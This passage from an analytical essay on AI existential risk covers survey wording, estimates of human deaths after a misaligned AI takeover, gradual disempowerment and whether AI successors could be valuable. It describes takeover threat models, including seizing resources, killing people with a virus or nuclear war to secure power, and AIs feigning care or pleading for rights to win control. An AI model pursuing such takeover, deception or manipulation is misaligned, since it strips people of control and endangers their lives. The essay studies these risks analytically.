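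This question is about what would be good or bad *for humanity*. A respondent could call human extinction extremely bad for humanity while expecting the universe to be full of happy minds afterwards. The survey is therefore very weak evidence of what AI researchers think of the value claim.

### Different names for the same number

Grace and colleagues give the exact wording of the questions and sometimes write "human extinction or severe disempowerment" in full. But they report the results under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and the main table's caption calls the figures probabilities "that AI causes human extinction". A reader who skims the paper will think half of the researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or more.

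Other researchers put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). They caution that the answers are not independent judgments, because the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts. The question is about extinction and disempowerment, but the researchers renamed it again, using "existential risk" in their title for the 10 percent figure. If existential risk means the risk of losing most of the future's value, using that term here assumes Carlsmith's sixth premise.

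*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the AI researchers' average of 16.2 percent. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. This paper, too, has "existential risk" in its title. The text correctly describes the paper's own question as being about extinction or severe disempowerment, but it calls the AI Impacts originals "extinction-risk questions".

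None of these researchers hides the wording of the survey questions, and "existential risk" is a common shorthand for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. But the shorthand misleads people when others quote a figure without the question. A journalist may report a 5 percent answer as the chance that AI kills everyone, and a philanthropist may treat it as the chance of losing everything the future could hold, though respondents estimated neither.

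The same confusion affects people who compare their own probabilities of "doom" or "x-risk", and it can make the danger sound smaller as well as larger. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 2021 figures for the first five premises thinks there is about a 5 percent chance of permanent disempowerment. If they put the value premise at 10 percent, because they expect AI systems to build something worthwhile, their probability of existential catastrophe by this route is about half a percent under the definitions that philosophers prefer. That lower figure will wrongly reassure a listener who mainly wants to know whether people will stay in control of their own lives. If the speaker instead announced a 5 percent chance of "doom", a listener who cares about the long-run future could take it as a 5 percent chance that the future is worthless, ten times what the speaker believes.

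Both uses of the words are defensible. Reserving "existential risk" for lost value follows the published definitions. "Doom" has no agreed definition, and a speaker who uses it for any permanent loss of human control is telling most listeners something they want to know. But if one person gives a low figure for lost value and another replies with a high figure for takeover, they haven't yet disagreed. Neither can tell whether the other is wrong until they give separate probabilities for takeover, human extinction and the loss of most value.

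### What podcast guests leave unsaid

People are less careful in conversation than in a paper, so it may be easier to find them shifting from one claim to the other there. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, said about AI risks between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently summarised each guest's views and broke them down into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value judgement. If an argument needed a premise that the guest hadn't stated, the models added it and marked it as implicit. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

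The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They paired pessimistic arguments with optimistic ones and used the models to find the basic points on which each pair differed. Causal beliefs accounted for about 40 percent of these points and forecasts for about 26 percent. Value judgements accounted for only 11 percent, although they made up nearly 17 percent of the premises. Koçak and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about existential risk mostly disagree about what AI will do and how, and much less about what would be desirable. One of their examples pairs Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently, though both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

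The value claim could still matter to the debate, because both sides may rely on it without disagreeing about it or arguing for it. If nearly every guest assumed that the future would be worthless without humans, the method would find very little disagreement on the point. Guests did leave many of their value judgements unstated. Across all the topics in the study, 42.5 percent were implicit, a higher share than for any other type of premise.

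Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by their causal story. The most common story on the pessimistic side of the existential-risk debate, with 14 arguments from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence eliminates or catastrophically harms humanity. Another, with 7 arguments from 6 speakers, was that AI makes humans obsolete and becomes a successor species. This second story ends with AI in the dominant role on Earth and humans marginal or obsolete, and it doesn't include a claim about whether the successors' world would be worse than ours.

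In only 3 arguments, from 2 speakers, the extinction of consciousness destroys all value. The claim about value is a separate step in these arguments. Value may depend on consciousness, in which case a world with no conscious minds would be worth nothing. This step is plausible because no conscious mind of any kind remains in the scenario. It wouldn't apply if conscious AIs succeeded humans.

A few optimistic guests denied that human extinction would make the future worthless. One thought extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a biological disaster, because AI would probably have some higher purpose and interesting things would still happen in the universe. Four speakers argued that machines could carry life from Earth and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died out.

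These counts suggest that guests rarely spelled out the value claim, but can't show how many relied on it. The researchers grouped arguments by mechanism rather than by how the speaker judged the outcome, so a guest who defended the value claim at length might appear only under the heading of a successor species. The guests on a single podcast may also be unusual, and what they said depended partly on Fridman's questions.

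Many of the pessimists probably didn't need the value claim. A guest who says that AI could kill everyone, and that people should therefore be careful, assumes that it would be terrible for everyone to die. Hardly anybody disputes that, and it requires no opinion about what an AI civilisation would be worth. A guest does need such an opinion to say that the danger outweighs every other problem because the whole future of the universe depends on it.

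## How misalignment, takeover and human deaths come apart

A misaligned AI may never take over, and one that does may leave people alive. Researchers who agree that a takeover would be a disaster disagree about how many people would die. Their estimates range from about half of humanity to nearly all of it. People could also lose control of the future without any misaligned AI seizing it.

### Why a takeover might kill everyone

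In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives two reasons why an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them.

One reason a misaligned AI might kill people is that it would want the resources they live on. Plants and animals contain energy that the AI could use to think faster or launch space probes sooner. The Sun holds far more, but Soares points out that the AI could take both. If the biosphere yields more energy than the AI uses to collect it, an indifferent AI will take that energy too. Even if the AI left the biosphere alone, it could kill everyone by surrounding the Sun with machinery to capture its light, because Earth would freeze.

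The other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than watching them forever, or making everything it builds strong enough to withstand whatever they create next.

He doesn't expect people to survive by being useful to an AI, either. The horse population fell sharply after the car arrived, and the remaining horses are kept because some people enjoy having them. An AI that could rearrange a person's atoms into a better worker would have no economic reason to keep the person alive.

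The risk that humans will build a rival AI is mainly a reason for a misaligned AI to kill people during a takeover or soon after it, while its hold on power is still fragile. One commenter on Soares's post observed that the AI could destroy human technology instead of killing people, since eight billion people without industry couldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. Many of them would die anyway, because they depend on global supply chains. Another commenter argued that an advanced AI civilisation could easily assign several superintelligent guards to every human.

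Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), but they were pessimistic long before it came out. In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that in 2022 Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

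In the book's online supplement, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* argues that the AI will start out on Earth, where it could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes. If it later surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could leave gaps to let light through to Earth, but it would have to keep the gaps in position and aim the collectors' waste heat away from the planet.

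### The cost of keeping people alive

Soares's critics mostly accept that an AI with effectively all power and no concern for people would kill them. Soares said several times in the comments that he was arguing only about such an AI, and that whether a real AI would care about people at all was a separate question. His critics think that question is the important one, because keeping people alive would take so little of a powerful AI's resources.

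In a reply to Soares's post, Christiano guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, mostly by saving time. An AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable might slow it down by about a month. During that month, the expansion of the universe would carry a few more galaxies permanently out of its reach. Christiano argued that because the gain is so small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than this on many causes, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

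Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reached a similar figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. In a discussion of the notes, he suggested that the AI might expand at full speed until it could build shelters, move people into them, pausing if necessary to avoid killing them, and then continue expanding. Such an AI might still boil the oceans. Preserving Earth as well would use more resources, though probably still less than a billionth, and keeping people only as emulations might take closer to a trillionth.

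A slight motive might come from training. Christiano thinks AI systems will probably form messy preferences, as people do, and that there are many ways they could come to care a little about the civilisation that made them. Humans, the only intelligent species anyone has been able to observe, spend a little on weaker creatures that can do nothing for them. Developers also train AI systems to imitate humans and reward them for being considerate.

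Soares argued in the comments on his post that the considerate behaviour of language models is not reassuring, because a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring in the same way itself. Even if a model did care about something, he expects its aims would match human aims only roughly, and would diverge from them once it was powerful enough to get exactly what it wanted. He thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

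An AI that cared nothing for people might also keep them alive because others would give it something in return. For example, it might preserve people, or at least records of their brains, in case it met aliens who wanted humans to survive and would trade for them. Some researchers take seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Christiano suggested that humans might run simulations of AI systems that wrongly believe they have won a conflict, and offer resources to the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to spare people. Greenblatt guessed that about 60 percent of his optimism came from trade and 40 percent from AI systems caring about people for their own reasons.

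Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he has never found the more exotic arguments about decision theory convincing. These arguments are a weak basis for confidence that people would survive, because they depend on what other beings exist, what those beings want and whether the AI thinks in the right way about beings it may never meet, and nobody has evidence about any of this.

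### Whether a low price is enough

According to the book's supplement, something can be easy to do and still not happen. You could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to live, which is very little for an AI that can harvest stars. But the AI would leave them that power only if it preferred their survival, or the consequences of their survival, to everything else it could do with 800 gigawatts.

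The strength of this reply depends on what it means to care slightly. Suppose the AI must give up one galaxy out of a billion to save humanity, and it values the last galaxy as much as the first. It might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but still prefer the extra galaxy to the humans. A critic in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes compared this to buying fruit. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than putting one percent of it into apples.

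Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources for humans however much that billionth turned out to be worth. He thinks this is a natural way to care because people do it. He argued that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The critic thought a highly capable AI was unlikely to share this trait, and suspected that the trait would limit the AI's general abilities.

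Neither side has shown which kind of preference advanced AI systems will have. Keeping people alive would take few resources, which makes survival much more plausible, because an AI would need to devote only a very small share of its resources to them. But if the AI always puts each resource to its best use, people survive only if supporting them is the best use of some resources.

### What a slight motive would preserve

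An AI that cared a little about people might not care about them in a way they would like. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the book's supplement, argues that an AI's other preferences would distort a slight preference for keeping humans. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of parasites that cause agony if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change it first.

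The supplement gives several examples, not meant as predictions, of what could go wrong if the AI ends up with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, so that humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for it to end. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might put copies of everyone's brain into a simulated world and leave them alone, and the first person to master that world would become its permanent dictator.

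Christiano had already answered a similar argument from Soares. He argued that when people try to help a creature and find that it hates what they are doing, they usually try something else. An AI with a slight wish to help could ask people what they thought of its plans, and it wouldn't need a perfect theory of human values to learn that they would rather not die. Soares replied that people might agree to each of a series of changes and end up in a situation they would never have chosen. But the exchange moved Soares somewhat from expecting an AI to kill people towards expecting it to keep them around and warp them.

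Soares is less certain that humans would die than his title may suggest. In the comments on his post, he said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting "a small future" on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo. He hadn't thought much about those outcomes because they matter little to him compared with losing the rest of the universe. One commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. To them, the difference between death and a small future would be enormous, even if both count as existential catastrophes under the usual definitions.

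### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt made the most detailed of these estimates, although he calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. His numbers are all guesses. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent if misaligned AI takes over, and expects that, on average, about 50 percent of the people now alive would die.

His definitions affect both figures. "Death" includes changing people without their informed consent if the change turns them into someone very different or they would find it as bad as dying. It includes turning people into emulations only if they would object on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human's death, in this sense, within 300 years. Many of the dangers described in the supplement, such as an AI that edits people to suit itself, would therefore count as death.

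Greenblatt considers three ways people might die. They could die because of the AI's industrial expansion, because the AI actively wants to kill them, or because killing them helps it take or keep power.

He starts with expansion. He gives about an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives 0.68, which he rounds to a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough.

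A slight motive might not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay would matter to it. Several AI systems might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might make a mistake or fail to act on the motive, as people and organisations often fail to act on very small priorities.

He then makes two adjustments. First, he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the AI cares enough about human survival to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on it, which would probably overcome these obstacles. This lowers the 20 percent to about 15 percent. Second, the AI might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with about a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

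| Cause of death, if AI takes over | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, counting extinction |
| The AI wants to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, counting extinction |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, counting extinction |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average, counting extinction |

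The extinction figures add up to 24 percent. If the causes are independent, the chance that people escape all of them is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 percent, so the chance of extinction is about 22 percent. Greenblatt rounds up slightly to "about 25 percent."

For expected deaths, he takes the 25 percent of cases in which everyone dies and adds the deaths in the other 75 percent, where he thinks about 35 percent of people would die on average:

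0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He doesn't show how he gets 35 percent, but it roughly fits his other numbers. If neither expansion nor the takeover causes extinction, expansion still kills about 16 percent of people on average, and the takeover kills about 21 percent. Together they kill about 34 percent, before adding the small number of deaths from an AI that wants to kill people.

An average of 50 percent could come from an equal chance that everyone dies or nobody does, so it doesn't mean that Greenblatt expects half of humanity to die.

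Greenblatt's result depends heavily on his 85 percent estimate that AI would care about people at least a little. A reader of his notes who agreed with the basic argument put that chance at 10 to 15 percent at most. The reader gave only about a 1 percent chance that training would make an AI care, because anyone able to make an AI care about real people would probably have been able to prevent the takeover. Most of the rest came from possible trade with aliens. Using 15 percent instead of 85 lowers the chance that the AI cares slightly, and that this is enough to save people, from 68 percent to 12 percent. Expansion would then kill a large share of humanity in nearly nine out of ten takeovers, unless the AI didn't want to expand quickly.

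Greenblatt has also become more pessimistic. Later in the discussion, he put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35 percent, and the chance of something like extinction at about 25 percent. If the 25 percent is for expansion alone, as it seems to be, and his other guesses haven't changed, his overall estimate for extinction rises to about 32 percent.

### How violent the takeover would be

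Greenblatt's figure for deaths in the takeover is even less certain than the one for expansion. He thinks the takeover might kill almost nobody or most people. A weaker AI would be more dangerous during a takeover because it might need to kill large numbers of people to win, whereas a very powerful one could ignore them. Failed takeover attempts by other AI systems could also kill many people.

One commenter thought the most likely route to extinction was an AI killing people to make its takeover easier. The commenter argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would still be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems, and that once it had enough robots, it could remove these threats by releasing an engineered virus. Greenblatt pointed out that human coups usually kill few people, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response from the survivors, while an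 AI that waited could gain power steadily. The commenter had already anticipated the comparison with coups, arguing that people who seize a country usually need its population afterwards, but an AI with robots wouldn't.

Another commenter suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war and let its robots rebuild. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of all people. Even if he is right, an AI could then kill the survivors, so we can't infer much from his guess about how many people would be alive at the end.

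Christiano thinks conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die. In his comment on Soares's post, he argued that a short delay would hardly matter to AI systems as a group, but could make one of them lose a war against an equal. So each might grab resources that people need, even if all of them would prefer to keep people alive. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that a takeover kills billions. Someone can therefore believe that AI systems will probably care a little about people and still expect a takeover to be horrifying.

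### An estimate near 89 percent

One critic of Greenblatt's numbers expects about 89 percent of people to die if AI takes over. The critic thinks either very few people will die or almost everyone will, because few situations would lead an AI to kill billions and then stop. In the critic's view, people would fight back rather than wait for the oceans to boil, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them as a threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low while they work, but deaths can rise very quickly once they fail. The critic also thinks a rogue AI might be irrational, since today's models often seem to misbehave when they slip into a disturbed or malicious persona. If so, calculating how little it would give up by sparing people might not help much in predicting what it would do.

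These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, but they don't show that it would kill nearly everyone. How likely that is depends on how often an AI could take power without a serious fight. If it often could, the same reasoning suggests that many takeovers would kill hardly anyone.

The critic's overall forecast gives a 29 percent chance that everyone dies or only a tiny number of people survive in something like a zoo. There is an 8 percent chance of something in between, and a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 percent of people. The 89 percent figure follows if takeover happens in the first two cases and never in the third. Counting everyone as dead in the first case and half of humanity in the second, the calculation is

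(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

But some of the cases with few deaths could also be takeovers. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were nearly bloodless takeovers, expected deaths given takeover would fall to about 33/47, or 70 percent. The estimate is high partly because it leaves out such takeovers.

These estimates may affect what people should do less than the size of the disagreement suggests. Greenblatt doesn't think moderate changes in them should alter anyone's actions much, and Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent.

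### Losing control without a takeover

Displacement could begin without a misaligned AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control bit by bit, through choices that each seem reasonable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, these institutions will have less reason to give people what they want.

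For example, a company that lets AI make its decisions may grow faster than one that waits for human managers, so its competitors copy it. Wages fall, and the government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies rather than workers. It then has less reason to listen to citizens, as is often true of governments that live on oil revenue. Citizens can still vote, but AI systems produce most of what they read and advise the politicians they elect. If police forces and armies also rely on machines, strikes and protests lose most of their force. Changes in one area make changes in the others harder to resist, and eventually people may be unable to reverse any of them.

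The AI systems in this story don't need to want power or disobey their owners. Greenblatt explicitly leaves out cases in which AI systems acquire power through payment or trade with humans and mostly keep their side of the deal, so his estimates of deaths don't cover much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Anyone estimating the chance of displacement has to add this possibility to the chance of takeover:

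P(displacement) = P(takeover) × P(displacement, given takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(displacement, given no takeover)

In the earlier invented example, the chance of displacement through takeover was 18 percent. Someone who also thinks there is a 10 percent chance of displacement if no takeover happens should add 8 points, for a total of 26 percent. Work that only prevents takeovers would not reduce those 8 points.

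Andrew Critch, who also wrote about prepotent AI with Krueger, has described how a process like this could kill everyone without any AI deciding to exterminate humanity. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines companies automating their management and then trading more and more with each other. People find it increasingly hard to understand or stop what the companies are doing. The companies no longer need human workers or customers, so their business doesn't depend on keeping Earth suitable for humans. They gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

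Aligning each company's AI may not be enough to prevent this. Systems that were really trying to do what their owners wanted would warn them that they were about to run out of oxygen. If the owners would then tell the systems to stop, Critch's story includes misaligned AI after all. But the owners may be unable to stop if any company that slows down goes bankrupt, just as countries can understand that an arms race is dangerous and still be unable to leave it. Aligned systems could help people negotiate and enforce an agreement to slow down together, so the outcome depends on whether people reach one while they still have enough power to enforce it.

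Another reply is that people don't need jobs to have influence. They could own the machines, or vote for a government that taxes the machines' owners and shares out the proceeds. Both depend on property rights and elections surviving after the people they protect have stopped being useful, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. If a few people kept control of the machines, most people could lose their influence while some humans still controlled the future. That would be a terrible loss for nearly everyone, but it would be a dictatorship or oligarchy rather than displacement in the sense used here.

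The argument about low costs also applies to Critch's story. An economy run by machines could become so rich that keeping people alive would cost it almost nothing, and some of its owners, governments or AI systems would probably want to do so. Gradual disempowerment could then end with everyone alive, comfortable and powerless. Extinction becomes more likely if the companies still compete so fiercely that none can afford even a small expense its rivals don't share. Greenblatt gives much the same reason for thinking that AIs with only a slight motive to keep people alive might fail to do so after a takeover.

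## Futures without biological humans, from good to worthless

If no biological humans remain, the universe could contain minds that remember being human, AI systems that enjoy their lives, machinery that feels nothing, or an enormous amount of pain. Estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill don't settle which of these would follow. A misaligned takeover is much more likely to lead to some of these futures than to others, and most of the ones people find easiest to accept begin with humans choosing them.

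### Emulations and enhanced descendants

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagines how someone could become an emulation while awake. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull, scans a thin layer of brain and writes a program that does everything the layer does. The patient can press a button to switch between the program and the living tissue. When the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on a computer.

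Moravec thinks the patient survives, because he takes a person to be a pattern of activity that could continue in a different material. If a person is instead a living brain, the surgeon has slowly killed the patient and made a copy. The difference matters a great deal on a person-affecting view, since a world of emulations could mean that everyone has lived on or that everyone has died. A total utilitarian mainly needs to know whether the emulations are conscious and whether their lives go well.

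People who become emulations, which are computer simulations of their brains, might have worse lives than they had hoped. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict how an economy of emulations would work. A business that needs another good worker can copy one, so competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running the hardware. Most emulations are copies of the same few people, fewer than a thousand, who make the best workers. Some copies exist only for the few hours it takes to finish a task. Biological humans live on their investments, at least for a while. Hanson thinks the emulations could still find their lives worth living, but someone who agreed to become one might have refused if they had known about these conditions.

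A misaligned AI is unlikely to let people choose whether to move into computers. It might emulate them without asking, because this would take even less of its resources than keeping their bodies alive. But those emulations would probably occupy a tiny part of the universe. On a total view, most of the future's value would then depend on what the AI did with the rest.

Enhancement could end the species more slowly. Over many generations, people might edit their genes and add devices to their bodies until nobody belonged to *Homo sapiens*. Nobody would have to die early, and the descendants would very probably be conscious, so the main doubt is whether they would value anything that people value now. In an online discussion of AI successors, one commenter expected the values of humanity's descendants in a million years to seem about as ridiculous as making paperclips. Another replied that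 a caveman would be horrified to learn that modern people have no caves, until he saw a house. People can give up nearly everything familiar and still want shelter, love and pleasure.

A takeover would probably interrupt this process, which requires people to control their own development for a long time. An AI might redesign people's bodies in similar ways, but to serve its own aims rather than theirs.

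### Handing over on purpose

People could also give the future to AI systems that aren't copies or descendants of anyone. Those systems and any other minds they created would live in it, and its value would depend on how well people had judged the systems.

An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, considers a handover to AI systems that pursue the good, and gives four replies to the worry that the result would be alien to human values. First, the future will probably be far from ideal without a handover, so a handover only has to do better than that. Second, human values will change greatly over long periods, whoever is in charge. Third, people could agree that present values govern the space around us, while AI systems use distant space to create as much value as possible. Fourth, on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want after ideal reflection.

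The deal is the most reassuring of these answers. A region around us large enough for everyone who dislikes the plan would still be a tiny share of the reachable universe, and biological humans wouldn't have to disappear. But all of these answers assume that the AI systems pursue the good, and people would have to establish that before they gave up control.

A misaligned takeover can't lead to this future, because people wouldn't have chosen it. The distinction is less clear if AI systems persuade people to hand over the future. In a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano worried that developers would build AI systems that look sympathetic and plead eloquently for their rights, but "want random garbage". Anyone who objected might look like a bigot. People would then hand over the future willingly because they had misjudged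 the systems.

### Conscious AI systems with foreign aims

A misaligned takeover could lead directly to a civilisation of conscious AI systems that want things no human asked for. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AI systems to be conscious. If he is right, their civilisation would contain beings whose lives matter, but it could still be a poor use of the universe.

In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano distinguishes being a moral patient from having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Christiano for 80,000 Hours, gave the example of pigs. He thinks people should make pigs' lives good, but he wouldn't give pigs a large share of the economy to organise as they would like.

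Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter more for the long-run future than whether it is a moral patient, because a powerful AI would reshape the universe to fit those preferences. He worries that compassionate people who argue for caring about AI welfare will inadvertently also argue for being happy with whatever AI chooses to do. Someone can care about AI welfare without accepting that conclusion. They may even want AI minds to fill the universe one day, and still refuse to let today's developers decide what those minds will want.

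Many people think of AI systems as humanity's children, and good parents don't insist that their children share all their aims. Christiano replies that people also create corporations. Optimists picture AI descendants spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art. He finds it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo doing the same and maximising its own strange kind of profit. He doesn't think either comparison is accurate, and uses the corporation mainly to make people less confident in the comparison with children. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a follow-up essay written partly with GPT-4, points out that children, unlike AI, share our biology and much of our experience. Corporations differ from AI too, because laws backed by the state restrain them.

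Christiano was very unsure how good an unaligned AI's future would be. If forced to guess, he would say that the chance of AI systems flourishing on their own terms makes up for about 25 percent of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI. He thought more reflection could lower this estimate to zero or raise it above 90 percent.

Any such figure also depends on who would use the galaxies otherwise. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, a commenter replying to Neyman guessed that control by a misaligned AI would be considerably better than nobody ever making heavy use of distant galaxies, but probably somewhat worse than no civilisation from Earth ever going into space, because aliens might then use those galaxies better. The commenter thought perhaps half of the value under a misaligned AI would come from acausal trade and half from the AI itself being valuable.

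### Christiano's simulated civilisation

Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of aligned AI. If an aligned future is worth 100 and extinction 0, that gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future must be worth more than 90. This standard is demanding, since he guesses that futures run by unaligned AI would be worth about 25 on average, though a few might be worth far more. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* says he gives little reason for choosing 10 percent. With a 50 percent chance of extinction, the standard would fall to 50.

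His argument that good successors could exist starts from the golden rule. He wants to relieve others' suffering even when they can give him nothing in return, largely because he would want them to help him if their positions were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens. An unaligned AI resembles an alien civilisation that humans have power over because humans got here first. If humans refuse to build any unaligned AI, they may run a serious risk of going extinct or of building something nobody would be happy with. He suggests that a "good cosmic citizen" might instead hand control to an unaligned AI.

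The argument is most persuasive if the strangers came about in the same way as humans. Someone who didn't yet know which species they would belong to would then have no reason to favour humanity's values over theirs. Christiano invents a case like this, which he says is an implausible way to build AI:

1. People simulate Earth on computers and rerun evolution until it produces an intelligent civilisation.
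2. Just before this civilisation reaches our level of technology, they show it the real world and give it control.
3. Every other civilisation in the universe that faces the same choice does the same.

The simulated people would be safer than we are. They already run on computers, so an ecological disaster couldn't easily wipe them out. They run perhaps a thousand times faster than biological brains and could keep up with any AI they built later. In the interview, Christiano compared this to getting good brain emulations without having to develop them.

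If every civilisation followed the plan, each would lose its own world and gain control of another's. The overall mix of values shaping the universe would stay the same, but no civilisation would have to take the 10 percent risk of extinction.

A selfish civilisation could ruin this by keeping its own world and accepting another. Christiano proposes testing simulated civilisations and releasing only the "nice" ones, those that would make the same offer to others. He adds that a selfish person might also have a reason to take part, because if we can't tell whether we are running the test or taking it, our own release may depend on our willingness to release others.

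The plan has serious practical problems. If only a tenth of civilisations would agree to the swap, people would need to run the simulation about ten times to find one. A civilisation might pretend to be nice. People would also have to predict its decision rather than fully simulate it, because at the crucial moment it would be running simulations of its own. In the discussion of the essay, Christiano argued that anyone able to rerun evolution could learn enough by watching how the simulated people behaved in many situations. A commenter thought that predicting aliens this well might be as hard as aligning AI. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* notes that the test could also be cruel, because the simulated people could probably suffer and simulations inside their simulations would multiply the harm.

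Christiano calls the plan "completely insane" and doesn't expect anyone to carry it out. He uses it to argue that at least one kind of unaligned AI would be about as good to build as an aligned one. If so, people need to find out how far an AI can differ from this case and still be a good successor. He has a weak intuition that small differences don't matter much. For example, life from a simulated planet 10 percent smaller than ours doesn't seem less valuable. But training an AI on text and rewarding it for finishing tasks differs from human evolution far more than that, so the thought experiment is little help in judging the resulting AI.

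Christiano still strongly prefers building aligned AI, even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor. A handover is hard to reverse, while aligned AI would let people keep thinking and hand over later if they still wanted to. He treats good successors as a backup in case alignment proves too difficult. In 2018, his best guess was that the highest-impact question in moral philosophy was which AI systems would be good successors, partly because few people had worked on it and it might need an answer before advanced AI arrived.

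Christiano was no more eager to hand over to machines in 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* what would make him ready to do it. He thought it unlikely that even in 100 years he would be happy to throw away the humans and start afresh with machines. AI development might take only years, but he thought people would naturally want several generations to decide what should replace them. He also didn't want an AI company to make the decision for everyone.

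### Whether a good successor is just an aligned AI

One commenter on Christiano's essay objected that the simulated civilisation isn't an example of a good unaligned AI. The commenter argued that people would release it only because they hoped it would turn out friendly, so an unaligned AI is morally valuable exactly when it turns out to be aligned.

This is true in the broad sense of "aligned" but not in Christiano's narrow one. The simulated people can't be trying to do what humans want, since they don't know that humans exist until someone shows them the real world.

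The objection is partly right, because humans can only judge a successor good by their own standards. So a good successor must share human values at some level, or at least want things that humans can appreciate. The match needn't be close. As the commenter argued, we can value another being's pleasure without enjoying the same things. People can be glad that a friend loves opera even if it bores them, and they could be glad about an AI civilisation that delighted in something they would never choose. People still disagree about how often this much overlap would occur if nobody designed it.

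### A civilisation with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a "Disneyland with no children", a highly advanced society that contains no conscious beings and nobody whose welfare matters. Its machines might make discoveries, trade and build extraordinary things, but nobody would benefit.

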